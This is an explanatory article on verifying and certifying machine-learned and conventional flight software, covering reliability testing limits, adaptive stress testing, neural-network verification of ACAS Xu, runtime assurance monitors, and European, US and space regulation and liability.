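For a failure that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is fewer than one per billion flight hours. Suppose failures occur at random, at an average rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of flying *T* hours without one is *e*^(−*λT*). For 95% confidence that the rate is below *λ*, the test must be so long that a worse system would pass it at most 5% of the time:

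*e*^(−*λT*) = 0.05, so *T* ≈ 3/*λ*.

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, *T* is three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to reach that total. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software would, strictly speaking, restart the count. The test hours must also resemble later service, since flights in calm weather reveal little about how the software performs in storms.

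Realistic test programmes can miss rare faults. The flaw behind the Qantas flight 72 upset had appeared once in 28 million flight hours, so 10,000 hours of testing would have had about one chance in 2,800 of exposing it.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could shorten testing by extrapolating from the bugs they had already removed. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after testers removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure per billion ten-hour flights. At ten inputs per second, finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years.

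Engineers can also run several separately written programs and put their outputs to a vote. But they can multiply the programs' failure rates only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could establish independence at such low rates.

Software that rarely receives input is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing would be enough for a program that received one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight-control software typically handles ten or more inputs per second, so engineers need other kinds of evidence.

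### Searching for likely failures

Computers can simulate flights much faster than aircraft can fly them. In Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws the wind, sensor errors and pilot's delay for each flight from probability distributions, runs the flight and counts the failures. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier certification method for collision avoidance that used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If none of those had ended in a near collision, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than two in a million encounters would.

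That figure would apply only to the simulated world. If the simulated pilots always responded within five seconds and real ones often took ten, the true rate could be much higher. Random simulation also produces mostly uneventful flights. If a near collision requires three independent events with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, it will occur about once in a million runs.

Adaptive stress testing looks for such combinations deliberately. It uses reinforcement learning, but to train the program that creates the difficulties rather than the one that flies. For collision avoidance, it works roughly as follows:

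1. A simulator runs an encounter in short steps, using models of the sensors, aircraft and pilots.
2. At each step, the search program supplies a seed for the simulator's random-number generators. The seed determines the chance events, such as a sensor error or a turn by the other aircraft.
3. If the run ends without a near collision, it gets the worst possible score. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a near collision as two aircraft passing within 100 feet (30 metres) vertically and 500 feet (152 metres) horizontally.
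4. If the run ends in a near collision, its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of its steps.
5. The search program tries more seeds like those that scored well.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely path to failure gets the highest score. Ranking paths by likelihood is useful because almost any system will fail if enough unlikely things happen together. A near collision that needs three one-in-a-thousand events has a probability of one in a billion, and developers would usually want to fix a one-in-a-million case first.

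Researchers on the ACAS X validation team applied the method to prototypes in encounters involving two or three aircraft. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes how they also tested ACAS X and the older TCAS in the same encounters, looking for cases where the two performed differently. They gave their results to the developers while the design could still change. This comparison is useful because a new system can be safer on average and still fail in situations that the old one handled.

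The method also works on route-planning software. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) shows a predicted turn that continued about 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) past the waypoint where it should have ended.

Adaptive stress testing can find a likely failure without showing how many others exist. Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, point out that it can miss very sparse failures and tends to return to ones like those it has already found. They propose searching widely in a fast, simple simulator and checking the results in a slower, more realistic one. In a preliminary test in a simple grid world, this reduced the number of realistic simulations needed. Aircraft simulations have many more variables, so a similar reduction remains to be shown there.

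Choosing tests carefully matters most when each one is slow. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, examines two neural networks that use a wing camera to keep a drone on the centreline of a runway. Each simulated run took about three minutes, so a computer could complete at most 480 a day. Their software used a statistical model of the results to choose new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where each result was most informative.

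In the tests, one network had a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the other made large errors far out on the opposite side. The steering controller tolerated both. He and Schumann used the results to design a monitor that selects whichever network is more reliable in current conditions, or a conventional fallback if neither is good enough. They also found that one set of training images came only from ordinary runs down the runway and left out aircraft joining it halfway along.

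### From simulation to orbit

Simulations can miss faults that appear only when the software runs on real equipment. Engineers therefore test in stages, and Hobbs and colleagues applied this approach to a neural network on a CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox. In their October 2026 study, the network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network issued a series of target orientations instead of driving the reaction wheels directly, and the satellite's existing attitude control system turned the satellite to each target.

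| Stage | What was real | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the network's software | Thousands |
| Processor test | The flight processor | 10 |
| Hardware test | The processor and a copy of the satellite's attitude control board | 8 |
| Orbit | Everything | A flight test |

The team used the simple simulations for training and adaptive stress testing, and ran a more detailed simulation before moving to the processor. They skipped tests with robots that imitate the satellite's motion, mainly because the network did not have to interpret camera images.

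The processor tests exposed two problems. The network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and the software calculated the target orientations incorrectly. The team had fixed neither problem after thousands of earlier simulations. Ten tests are far too few to measure a failure rate, since a system that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten about once in 18 attempts. But many integration errors affect every run, so they show up in the first few tests.

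In orbit, the network turned the sensor away from its target as the Sun approached and kept it outside the 45-degree limit. The ground tests reproduced the satellite's orientation to within about 5 degrees for most of the flight, with larger differences while it settled after big turns. Hobbs and colleagues made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions, so it shows that the simulators modelled the satellite well, but not that engineers could have predicted the flight.

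The team had not yet tested how the network responds to deliberate faults, such as a failed sensor or reaction wheel. Their satellite also had guardrails, another name for runtime assurance, but the team left a full account of how these performed for a later paper.

### Performance watchdogs

Hobbs and colleagues also tried a watchdog, a program that predicts how well a neural network is about to perform. Unlike the monitor in a runtime assurance system, it can warn that the network will soon fail at its task even when the vehicle is in no danger.

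Their watchdog, BetterNet, is a statistical model that reads the values inside the network as it calculates each command. The team fitted it to simulated flights so that it could use those values to estimate the probability that the satellite would meet both the pointing and the Sun requirements. It also calculates how unusual the situation is compared with the simulations, because it might otherwise produce a confident estimate in conditions the simulations didn't cover.

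When the team ran BetterNet on data from the mission, its predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds. The satellite stopped meeting the pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds, nearly six minutes later. In an operational system, an operator could use that warning time to reschedule an observation or switch to another controller.

The network was working as designed at 1,250 seconds when it sacrificed pointing accuracy to avoid the Sun. BetterNet's unusualness score stayed low because the simulations had contained similar cases. The test shows that the watchdog could predict a familiar conflict between two goals, but one event cannot establish how often it would give false warnings or whether it would detect a failure unlike any in the simulations.

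### Proving a property of a neural network

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a range. In formal verification, engineers state a property mathematically, and a program called a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property. Engineers can study any counterexample it finds. If the solver shows that none can exist, it has proved the property.

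Many of the networks that researchers verify use ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. It is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Suppose a tiny network steers a drone back to its route. Its input *x* is the drone's distance from the route in tens of metres, negative on one side and positive on the other, and its output *y* is a turn rate in degrees per second:

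*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Engineers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 2 when *x* is between −3 and 3. A quick check is to find the range of each unit separately. *h*₁ lies between 0 and 4, and *h*₂ between 0 and 2, so *y* is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove the property because it allows *h*₁ to be 4 while *h*₂ is 0, which no value of *x* can produce.

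The solver can instead split the problem according to which units are active.

| *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Values of *x* | Output *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | −3 to −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | −1 to 1 | *x* + 1 | 2 |
| Active | Active | 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | None | Impossible | None |

Within each case, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest value. That value is at most 2 in every case, so the property holds for every permitted *x*, including values that nobody would have thought to test.

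Two units give four cases, and each additional unit doubles the number. A network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Practical solvers avoid checking most of them. If *x* is known to be between 2 and 3, for example, both units must be active and no split is necessary. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that delays each split until simpler adjustments have failed repeatedly. They found that splitting about 10% of the units often made the limits on the rest tight enough to settle them all.

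### ACAS Xu from 2017 to 2026

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones, which advises turns instead of climbs. The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes, while the 45 networks designed to replace it took up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLU units and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

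They checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and others on only one. The table gives examples.

| Property | Networks proved | Networks with a counterexample | Networks on which time ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores well enough when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst choice in similar conditions | 1 | 35 | 0 |
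| The network never advises "clear of conflict" in a set of encounters with the other aircraft directly ahead | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| The network advises "strong right" when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proofs in the first row took almost 110 hours of computing. After finding the 35 counterexamples in the second row, the researchers reconsidered the property instead of the networks. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which avoids constant changes of instruction, and the researchers judged this acceptable even when the other aircraft was far away. A counterexample therefore shows that the network's output violates the written property, and people still have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

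Verification tools have since become much faster, and researchers compare them in an annual competition. Its main safeguards are that the tools run on hardware of equal cost and that entrants must choose their settings before the final test sets become public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In both 2025 and 2026, the best tools used graphics processors to calculate limits on the units' values and split the problem only where those limits were too loose.

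The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu queries based on the same ten properties. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled every query, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47. Each query had a time limit of 116 seconds, although some had originally taken days. For networks of this size, computing time is no longer the main obstacle to proving such properties.

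Verification tools have had mixed results on larger networks. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. But it settled only 38 of 60 queries about other image classifiers, which the test's organisers had selected to include difficult cases. Difficulty depends on the query and on how the network was trained, as well as on the network's size.

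Engineers cannot easily write a formula for every camera image of a runway. One test in the competition instead joined a taxiing controller to a second network that generates runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries about the combined network. Their proofs cover every image the second network can generate within the stated limits, but a real camera may capture a wet surface or a shadow that this network cannot generate.

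The tools can also be wrong. Three of the 13 entrants gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample on the ACAS Xu queries. Across the main competition, the winner made one such error and another tool made 94. Over two months, an AI coding assistant wrote most of Vibecheck, which finished second and had no recorded errors. Good results on known problems are encouraging, but for flight software, engineers would want a proof that a separate, simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues list such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

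Rounding causes some of the uncertainty. Many solvers treat numbers as exact, but computers store them to a limited precision, so an output very close to a limit may fall on one side of it in the proof and on the other in flight. Katz and colleagues checked how much rounding error had built up in their calculations, but said that this did not guarantee a correct result. A designer can reduce the danger by proving that outputs stay within a slightly stricter limit than the aircraft needs.

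### Proving that a moving aircraft stays safe

Whether aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them, so a single correct advisory does not guarantee a safe flight. Engineers can model this as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with decisions that a computer or pilot makes at distinct moments.

In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used this approach on the airliner version of ACAS X. For each type of advisory, they worked out the situations in which an aircraft that obeyed it could not come within the near-collision distance. They checked the argument with a theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules.

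A simplified case shows how such a condition works. Suppose the other aircraft flies level. In *t* seconds it will be within 500 feet horizontally, and it is now *d* metres below. The pilot receives an instruction to climb, waits *τ* seconds, accelerates upwards at *a* until the aircraft is climbing at speed *v*, and keeps climbing until the two have passed. If the aircraft reaches its full climb speed in time, the advisory is safe when

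*d* + *v*(*t* − *τ*) − *v*²/2*a* ≥ 30 metres.

Suppose both aircraft are at the same height and *t* is 15 seconds. With the standard climb described earlier, the advisory is safe if the pilot waits 5 seconds, because the pilot's aircraft still gains 64 metres. It is not safe if the pilot waits 10 seconds, because the aircraft gains only 26 metres. The formula covers every combination of height, time and delay, including those a simulation would not sample.

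Jeannin and colleagues compared their proved conditions with the advice from a development version of ACAS X and found some situations in which the two conflicted. Developers could examine each one and decide whether the advice was dangerous or the proof's assumptions were too strict. But the proof assumes that pilots respond strongly enough, and almost a third of responses in the European radar data were too weak.

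Proofs are harder when a neural network steers continuously. At each step, the solver has to calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach. To avoid missing any, it makes the set slightly too large, and the excess builds up from step to step. Baheri and colleagues describe calculations that typically cover the next 5 to 20 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues consider formal proofs about neural networks impractical for complex spacecraft control, because such proofs work only for simple systems over short periods.

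Instead of following the motion step by step, engineers can sometimes find a certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state, and prove that the number always changes in the right direction as the vehicle moves. The control barrier functions described earlier are one type of certificate. In the 2026 competition, two tools settled all 80 queries about a certificate for a neural network that stabilises a small quadrotor drone in simulation. To make the problem manageable, the researchers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small neural network. The proofs therefore apply to that approximation, and someone still has to show how closely it matches a real drone.

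### Proving the monitor instead of the network

If a trusted monitor and backup controller can keep the vehicle safe whatever the network commands, engineers can prove that part of the system and leave the network unverified. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, did this at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their theorem says that the whole system stays safe if engineers can prove three things:

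- The vehicle starts in a safe state, with either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition satisfied.
- While the network flies, the vehicle stays safe, and if the monitor's condition fails, the handover condition holds.
- From any state that meets the handover condition, the backup keeps the vehicle safe.

One of their examples is a drone that follows another and must stay at least a distance *D* behind it. The monitor checks the gap at least every *τ* seconds, and the backup brakes with deceleration *A*. Let *w* be the largest possible difference between the two drones' speeds. In the worst case, the follower closes at *w* for *τ* seconds before the monitor detects the danger, then brakes until it matches the leader's lowest speed. A simple calculation puts the gap at which the monitor must act at

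*D* + *wτ* + *w*²/2*A*.

If *D* is 20 metres, *w* is 10 metres per second and *A* is 2 metres per second squared, checking every half second requires 50 metres, while checking every two seconds requires 65 metres.

While working on the formal proof, Slagel and colleagues found that it needed a limit on the time between checks, *τ* ≤ *w*/*A*, or 5 seconds with these numbers. Tests that happened to use fast sensors would not have revealed that requirement. They also proved designs in which a drone swerves around an oncoming one or turns back before leaving its permitted airspace.

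The proof in the drone example assumes that the network never exceeds a maximum speed, a limit that another part of the aircraft has to enforce. It also assumes that the leader never flies more slowly than its stated minimum, so the proof would not apply if the leader stopped suddenly.

Some certificates are too complex to prove for every possible state before flight. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) propose a monitor that proves them during flight for the states the vehicle could reach in the next few seconds. A grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion points, while a single path through it may need only about 100. The monitor has to check a region around the path because the vehicle's exact course can't be predicted, but that region is still much smaller than the whole grid.

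The guarantee from Henzinger and colleagues' method depends on timing. If the monitor observes the vehicle every half second and the fallback needs 10 seconds to work, each check must look 11 seconds ahead to cover two observation intervals plus the fallback. The computer must also finish each check before the next observation. They report that the method detected violations in a simulated satellite rendezvous and needed little extra computing. But if a proof fails during flight, it is too late to delay the launch, so the vehicle needs a fallback that works from wherever it is.

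### When the model or the sensor is wrong

A proof can be correct and the aircraft still be in danger if its sensors are wrong. In the climb example, the advisory was safe because the aircraft would gain 64 metres. But the sensors might show the other aircraft at the same height when it is really 40 metres higher. A pilot who responds exactly as the proof assumes would then climb through the other aircraft's height and end up only 24 metres above it, which counts as a near collision.

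Engineers can include measurement error in the proof. If they assume the measured height difference could be wrong by up to 40 metres, the climb must gain at least 70 metres instead of 30, so the advisory has to come almost a second earlier. The proof then holds only for errors up to 40 metres. If larger errors occurred once in 10 million flight hours, and one in ten of them destroyed the aircraft, the loss rate would be one in 100 million hours even with a perfect proof, which is ten times the one-in-a-billion target.

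Engineers may also prove the wrong property. The software in ispace's first lunar lander rejected a sudden jump in measured altitude, as designed. A proof that it always rejected such jumps would not have prevented the crash, because this jump was real. Similarly, a proof that an ACAS Xu network gives the right advice for an aircraft two kilometres away offers no protection if the sensors report that distance for an aircraft that is closer.

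Engineers therefore still need tests after a proof, but they can test things that are easier to measure. Hundreds or thousands of trials, rather than billions of hours, may be enough to measure how long pilots usually take to respond, how strongly a drone brakes or how large its ordinary altimeter errors are. Extreme errors are harder to measure because they are rare, so the aircraft should also check in flight that its readings and movements stay within the limits assumed in the proof, and switch to a fallback if they do not.

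## Certification rules and who is responsible

Regulators decide how much testing and proof to require from a manufacturer before its software can fly. They have established rules for conventional aircraft software, but most of their rules for machine-learned components are still drafts. For spacecraft, each agency approves only part of a mission, and much navigation software needs no approval.

### How conventional software earns approval

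Engineers list what each aircraft system does, work out what harm could result if it stops or malfunctions, and give its software a level from A to E based on that harm. The common US and European standard, DO-178C, sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition in every decision |
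| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: a much heavier workload, or minor injuries | 62 | Every line of code |
| D | Minor: a slightly heavier workload | 26 | The requirements only |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a rule commands a pull-up if the aircraft is sinking too fast and its landing gear is up. At Level C, one test that triggers the command is enough. At Level B, engineers also need a test that doesn't trigger it. At Level A, they need three tests to show that each condition affects the decision: one in which both conditions hold, one in which only the sink-rate condition fails, and one in which only the landing-gear condition fails.

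Engineers must also link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must remove or justify any code without a requirement, because it might do something unintended. These rules take the place of a measured failure rate, since no practical test could show that software fails less than once in a billion hours.

### What learning assurance checks

Engineers cannot trace a trained network step by step from requirement to code. They can require a camera system to recognise a runway from three kilometres away, but they cannot turn that requirement into rules for individual pixels. The network learns the task from training examples instead, so EASA wants engineers to check the examples and the training as carefully as they would check code, which it calls learning assurance.

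EASA has tried out its guidance on a visual landing system from the company Daedalean. For a network that finds runways in camera images, the work would go roughly like this:

1. Engineers define the operational domain, including the distances, runway types, light and weather that the network must handle.
2. They collect images that cover the whole domain, check the labels, and set some images aside for testing.
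3. They train the network on the ground and record each step, so that they can trace every version to its data.
4. They measure its errors on the test images, estimate how much worse it could be in service, and check that small changes to an image don't upset it.
5. They freeze the network, move it to the aircraft's computer and show that it still behaves the same way.
6. They monitor it in service, and make any updates on the ground.

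A statistical bound can help with the fourth step. If a network gets a fraction *p* of *n* independent test images wrong, engineers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below

*p* + √(1.5/*n*).

With errors on 2% of 10,000 images, the limit is about 3.2%, a margin of 1.2 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 0.12 points would take a million images. The images must also come from the same mix of conditions as those in service. Engineers learn much less from a thousand frames of one landing than from one frame from each of a thousand landings.

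Regulators have little basis for trusting neural networks with the most dangerous tasks. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues point out in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) that there is no broadly accepted way to determine a learned component's failure rate. EASA therefore initially refused to accept learned components at Levels A and B.

A monitor might get around that limit. In one established design that Fenn and colleagues discuss, a simple monitor meets Level A while the complex software it supervises meets only Level C, an arrangement similar to ASTM F3269. It is unclear how much this would help in Europe, where, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system. A manufacturer would probably have to show that the monitor catches the network's dangerous outputs, and Fenn and colleagues warn that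 checking only that outputs fall within a permitted range may not be enough.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA also classifies AI by how much authority it has, using three main levels plus a Level 0 for software that has no link to decisions. The examples below for Levels 1 and 2 are based on 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website. The Level 3 examples are hypothetical.

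| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A person decides, and the AI improves the information they have | A clearer weather radar picture |
| 1B | A person decides, and the AI helps them choose | A suggested route |
| 2A | The AI acts under supervision to help a person reach their goal | Autopilot adjustments |
| 2B | The AI and a person work towards a shared goal, under supervision | Managing several air traffic control tasks |
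| 3A | The AI decides and acts, but a person can override it | A learned version of Autoland |
| 3B | The AI decides and acts, and nobody can override it | A learned pull-up that the pilot cannot interrupt |

EASA assesses both how much authority a system has and how much harm it could do, because one doesn't determine the other. For example, a Level 1 system that suggests the wrong altitude near a mountain could do more harm than a Level 3 system that controls the cabin lights.

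The time a pilot has to react also limits which level a designer can choose. Level 2 depends on human oversight, so a learned system that pulls the aircraft up when the pilot has one second left would not really fit there. It would belong at Level 3, even though it might act for only a few seconds in the aircraft's life.

### The two European drafts

On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, known as NPA 2025-07. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover Levels 1 and 2, and systems trained by supervised or unsupervised learning. Supervised learning uses examples with the right answers attached, while unsupervised learning looks for patterns in data without such answers.

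According to 120magl, the proposal excludes software that keeps learning in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. It would sort hazards into five classes, from deaths to no effect, and use each hazard's class and likelihood to decide how much evidence a manufacturer needs.

EASA's proposal is not yet binding. Ryan reported on 10 September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA still had not published its responses. The proposal is also only a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the framework to the rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields.

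In the meantime, EASA sets special conditions for individual projects. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that EASA's AI programme manager thought a system for detecting other aircraft might be approved early in 2026. Britain is taking a similar approach. The UK CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* explains that the existing rules for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

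EASA's second draft goes further than the first but has less legal weight. On 3 June 2026, EASA published the proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which explains its thinking but is not binding. EASA says this issue adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train the network on the InnoCube satellite, and symbolic AI, which reasons from stated facts and rules. It also covers Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and in September EASA still described the issue as proposed.

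Regulators have traditionally certified systems based on how much harm they could do if they failed, without giving credit for accidents they might prevent. The concept paper would change this. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper, a system with a proven net safety benefit could qualify for a required assurance level one step lower, except for the most catastrophic failures. This would help a system that rescues many aircraft and occasionally malfunctions, but its maker would need reliable evidence of the rescues before the system was in wide use. EASA would also let systems run in the background on real flights to collect data.

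Rules may arrive well before the systems they cover. In Halldale, Andrew Mitchell says EASA expects no approvals even at Level 2 before 2035.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, records, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as a response to them.

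In July 2026 the EU extended this duty to seven more articles of its main aviation law. Existing aviation authorities keep their role in approval and enforcement, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for the high-risk duties on AI built into regulated products. The amended act excludes software that only adds convenience or optimises performance, which might exempt a tool that only saves fuel.

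Article 14 of the AI Act requires designers to make effective human oversight possible while a high-risk system is in use. As far as is proportionate, the people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, reject its output and stop it. A pilot with an autopilot disconnect button can do most of this during a long cruise, but has much less control in a pull-up with one second to spare.

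The concept paper suggests two kinds of oversight for Level 3. In remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert. This works only if the alert comes early enough and the radio link holds. In delegated oversight, an independent system watches in place of a person, much like the monitor in runtime assurance.

Delegated oversight may be the only kind fast enough to prevent some accidents, but it is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which refers to oversight by natural persons, not by a monitor. EASA could argue that people exercise oversight when they design, test and limit the monitor, and that aviation rules only have to take Article 14 into account. It is unclear whether lawmakers and courts will accept that argument.

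### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA has begun with individual applications instead of general rules. An applicant with a new kind of technology negotiates an issue paper, which records what evidence the agency will accept. Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude adviser, a Level D function, uses a neural network. The company described the network's design, operational domain, training data, training process and test results. The FAA required the network to meet the usual standards.

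This approach lets the agency learn from a harmless example but gives other companies less guidance. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US transport department's repository, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI.

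The FAA also limits its first approvals to "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, rather than "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It wants measurements of the finished network, including its expected error, the confidence in its output, and how much that output shifts when an input changes slightly. For example, a one-degree change in air temperature should not normally move a recommended altitude by thousands of feet.

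EASA and the FAA are both helping to develop a shared standard, which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE call ARP6983 and ED-324 respectively. If both regulators accepted it, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence for both markets, as it does now with DO-178C. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning in networks that do not change in service, up to Level C, and leaves out human factors and information security.

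The standard is late. The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a working group meeting on 7 December. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would need is due in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA needs the standard in time for its own rules, while the FAA thinks it focuses too much on how engineers develop a network and too little on the finished product. Both concerns are reasonable. A careful process can still produce a bad network, but test results mean little if nobody knows where the data came from.

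NPA 2025-07 covers unsupervised learning, but the first issue of the standard does not, so a company using unsupervised learning would have rules to meet but no agreed method for meeting them. Neither document covers a flight controller trained by reinforcement learning.

### Objections from industry and pilots

Manufacturers and pilots both say that AI should meet the same standards as other aircraft systems. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that AI should face no higher safety requirements than a conventional system with the same risk, while pilots' unions fear that it will face lower ones.

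The manufacturers are right that a crash is equally bad for passengers whether a neural network or conventional code caused it. But showing that the two are equally safe can require different evidence. EASA told Asia-Pacific regulators that a network's behaviour depends heavily on its data and is hard to describe fully through requirements, so the agency asks for extra evidence in proportion to the risk.

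Manufacturers also say that other regulators should handle bias and discrimination. EASA has less freedom to leave these out, because the AI Act's data rules cover bias. The association warns against regulators acting alone, since an aircraft built in one country has to fly in others. EASA says it does not expect anyone to copy its model unchanged. In June 2026 it agreed with the FAA to align approval routes and speed up the introduction of flight-deck automation, as Ryan reported in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (2026).

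The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale, rejects even limited operational authority for AI in safety-critical work. It considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach their outputs. It also warns that a network operating outside its operational domain may produce an invented answer without alerting the crew. The association also wants to stop manufacturers from exploiting pilots' flight data commercially.

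EASA replies that it will limit how critical the first AI systems can be, ban learning in service and require explanations that crews can use. These measures address the unions' concerns about opaque software, but not their objection to giving it authority. The unions want people to make every decision, but at Level 2 the AI may act by itself under supervision. Others have concerns too, as CAPA reports that 66.7% of respondents to an EASA survey on AI ethics rejected at least one of its scenarios.

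### Separate licences in space

Spacecraft have no equivalent of the certificate that covers an airliner's whole design. In the United States, approval depends on what a mission does and whom it could harm.

| Body | What it controls | What that leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | Danger to the public from launch and re-entry | Most protection for people on board, and navigation in orbit |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Radio use, with conditions on debris and collisions | Approval of the software that chooses manoeuvres |
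| NASA | Vehicles that carry its astronauts or visit the Space Station | Private missions elsewhere |

The FAA's 2020 launch rules limit expected public casualties to 1 per 10,000 launches, but they do not require a capsule to be safe for its passengers. In 2024, Congress extended a ban on most federal rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft. The extended ban runs until January 2028, and the people aboard instead sign a statement that they understand the risks.

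NASA has stricter rules for its own crews. Its human-rating requirements include a way for astronauts to override automation, unless taking over would itself cause a catastrophe. A company flying private passengers on a separate mission can choose to follow the same standard.

Satellite operators need a licence from the FCC because their satellites use radio. Under the FCC's 2020 rules, an applicant must keep each satellite's lifetime risk of hitting a large object below 1 in 1,000. But applicants may count the risk as zero while a satellite can manoeuvre effectively to avoid collisions. The calculation therefore depends on avoidance software that the FCC does not certify. Nobody had to approve Starlink's manoeuvre threshold of 3 in 10 million as a safety standard, though the FCC can attach conditions to licences and require reports.

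The gap is wider for missions beyond Earth orbit. AstroForge's Autonomy-1 will need permission to launch and to transmit, but neither requires a test of whether its software can navigate. A spacecraft lost in deep space is unlikely to hurt anyone, so light regulation makes sense there, but less so in crowded orbits, where one operator's mistake can destroy another's satellite. In August 2025 the US president ordered the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising missions that existing licences do not cover.

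### Who is liable for damage

Passengers on an international flight usually do not have to prove who or what caused a crash. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, the airline owes proven damages of up to about $200,000 for each passenger killed or injured, even if it did nothing wrong. It can avoid paying more than that by showing that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

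US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, but it is hard to hold a pilot responsible for software that nobody on board can override. EASA suggests that regulators ask each applicant who remains responsible under advanced automation, but gives no general answer. The FAA says accountability rests with the designers and developers. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability to the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash.

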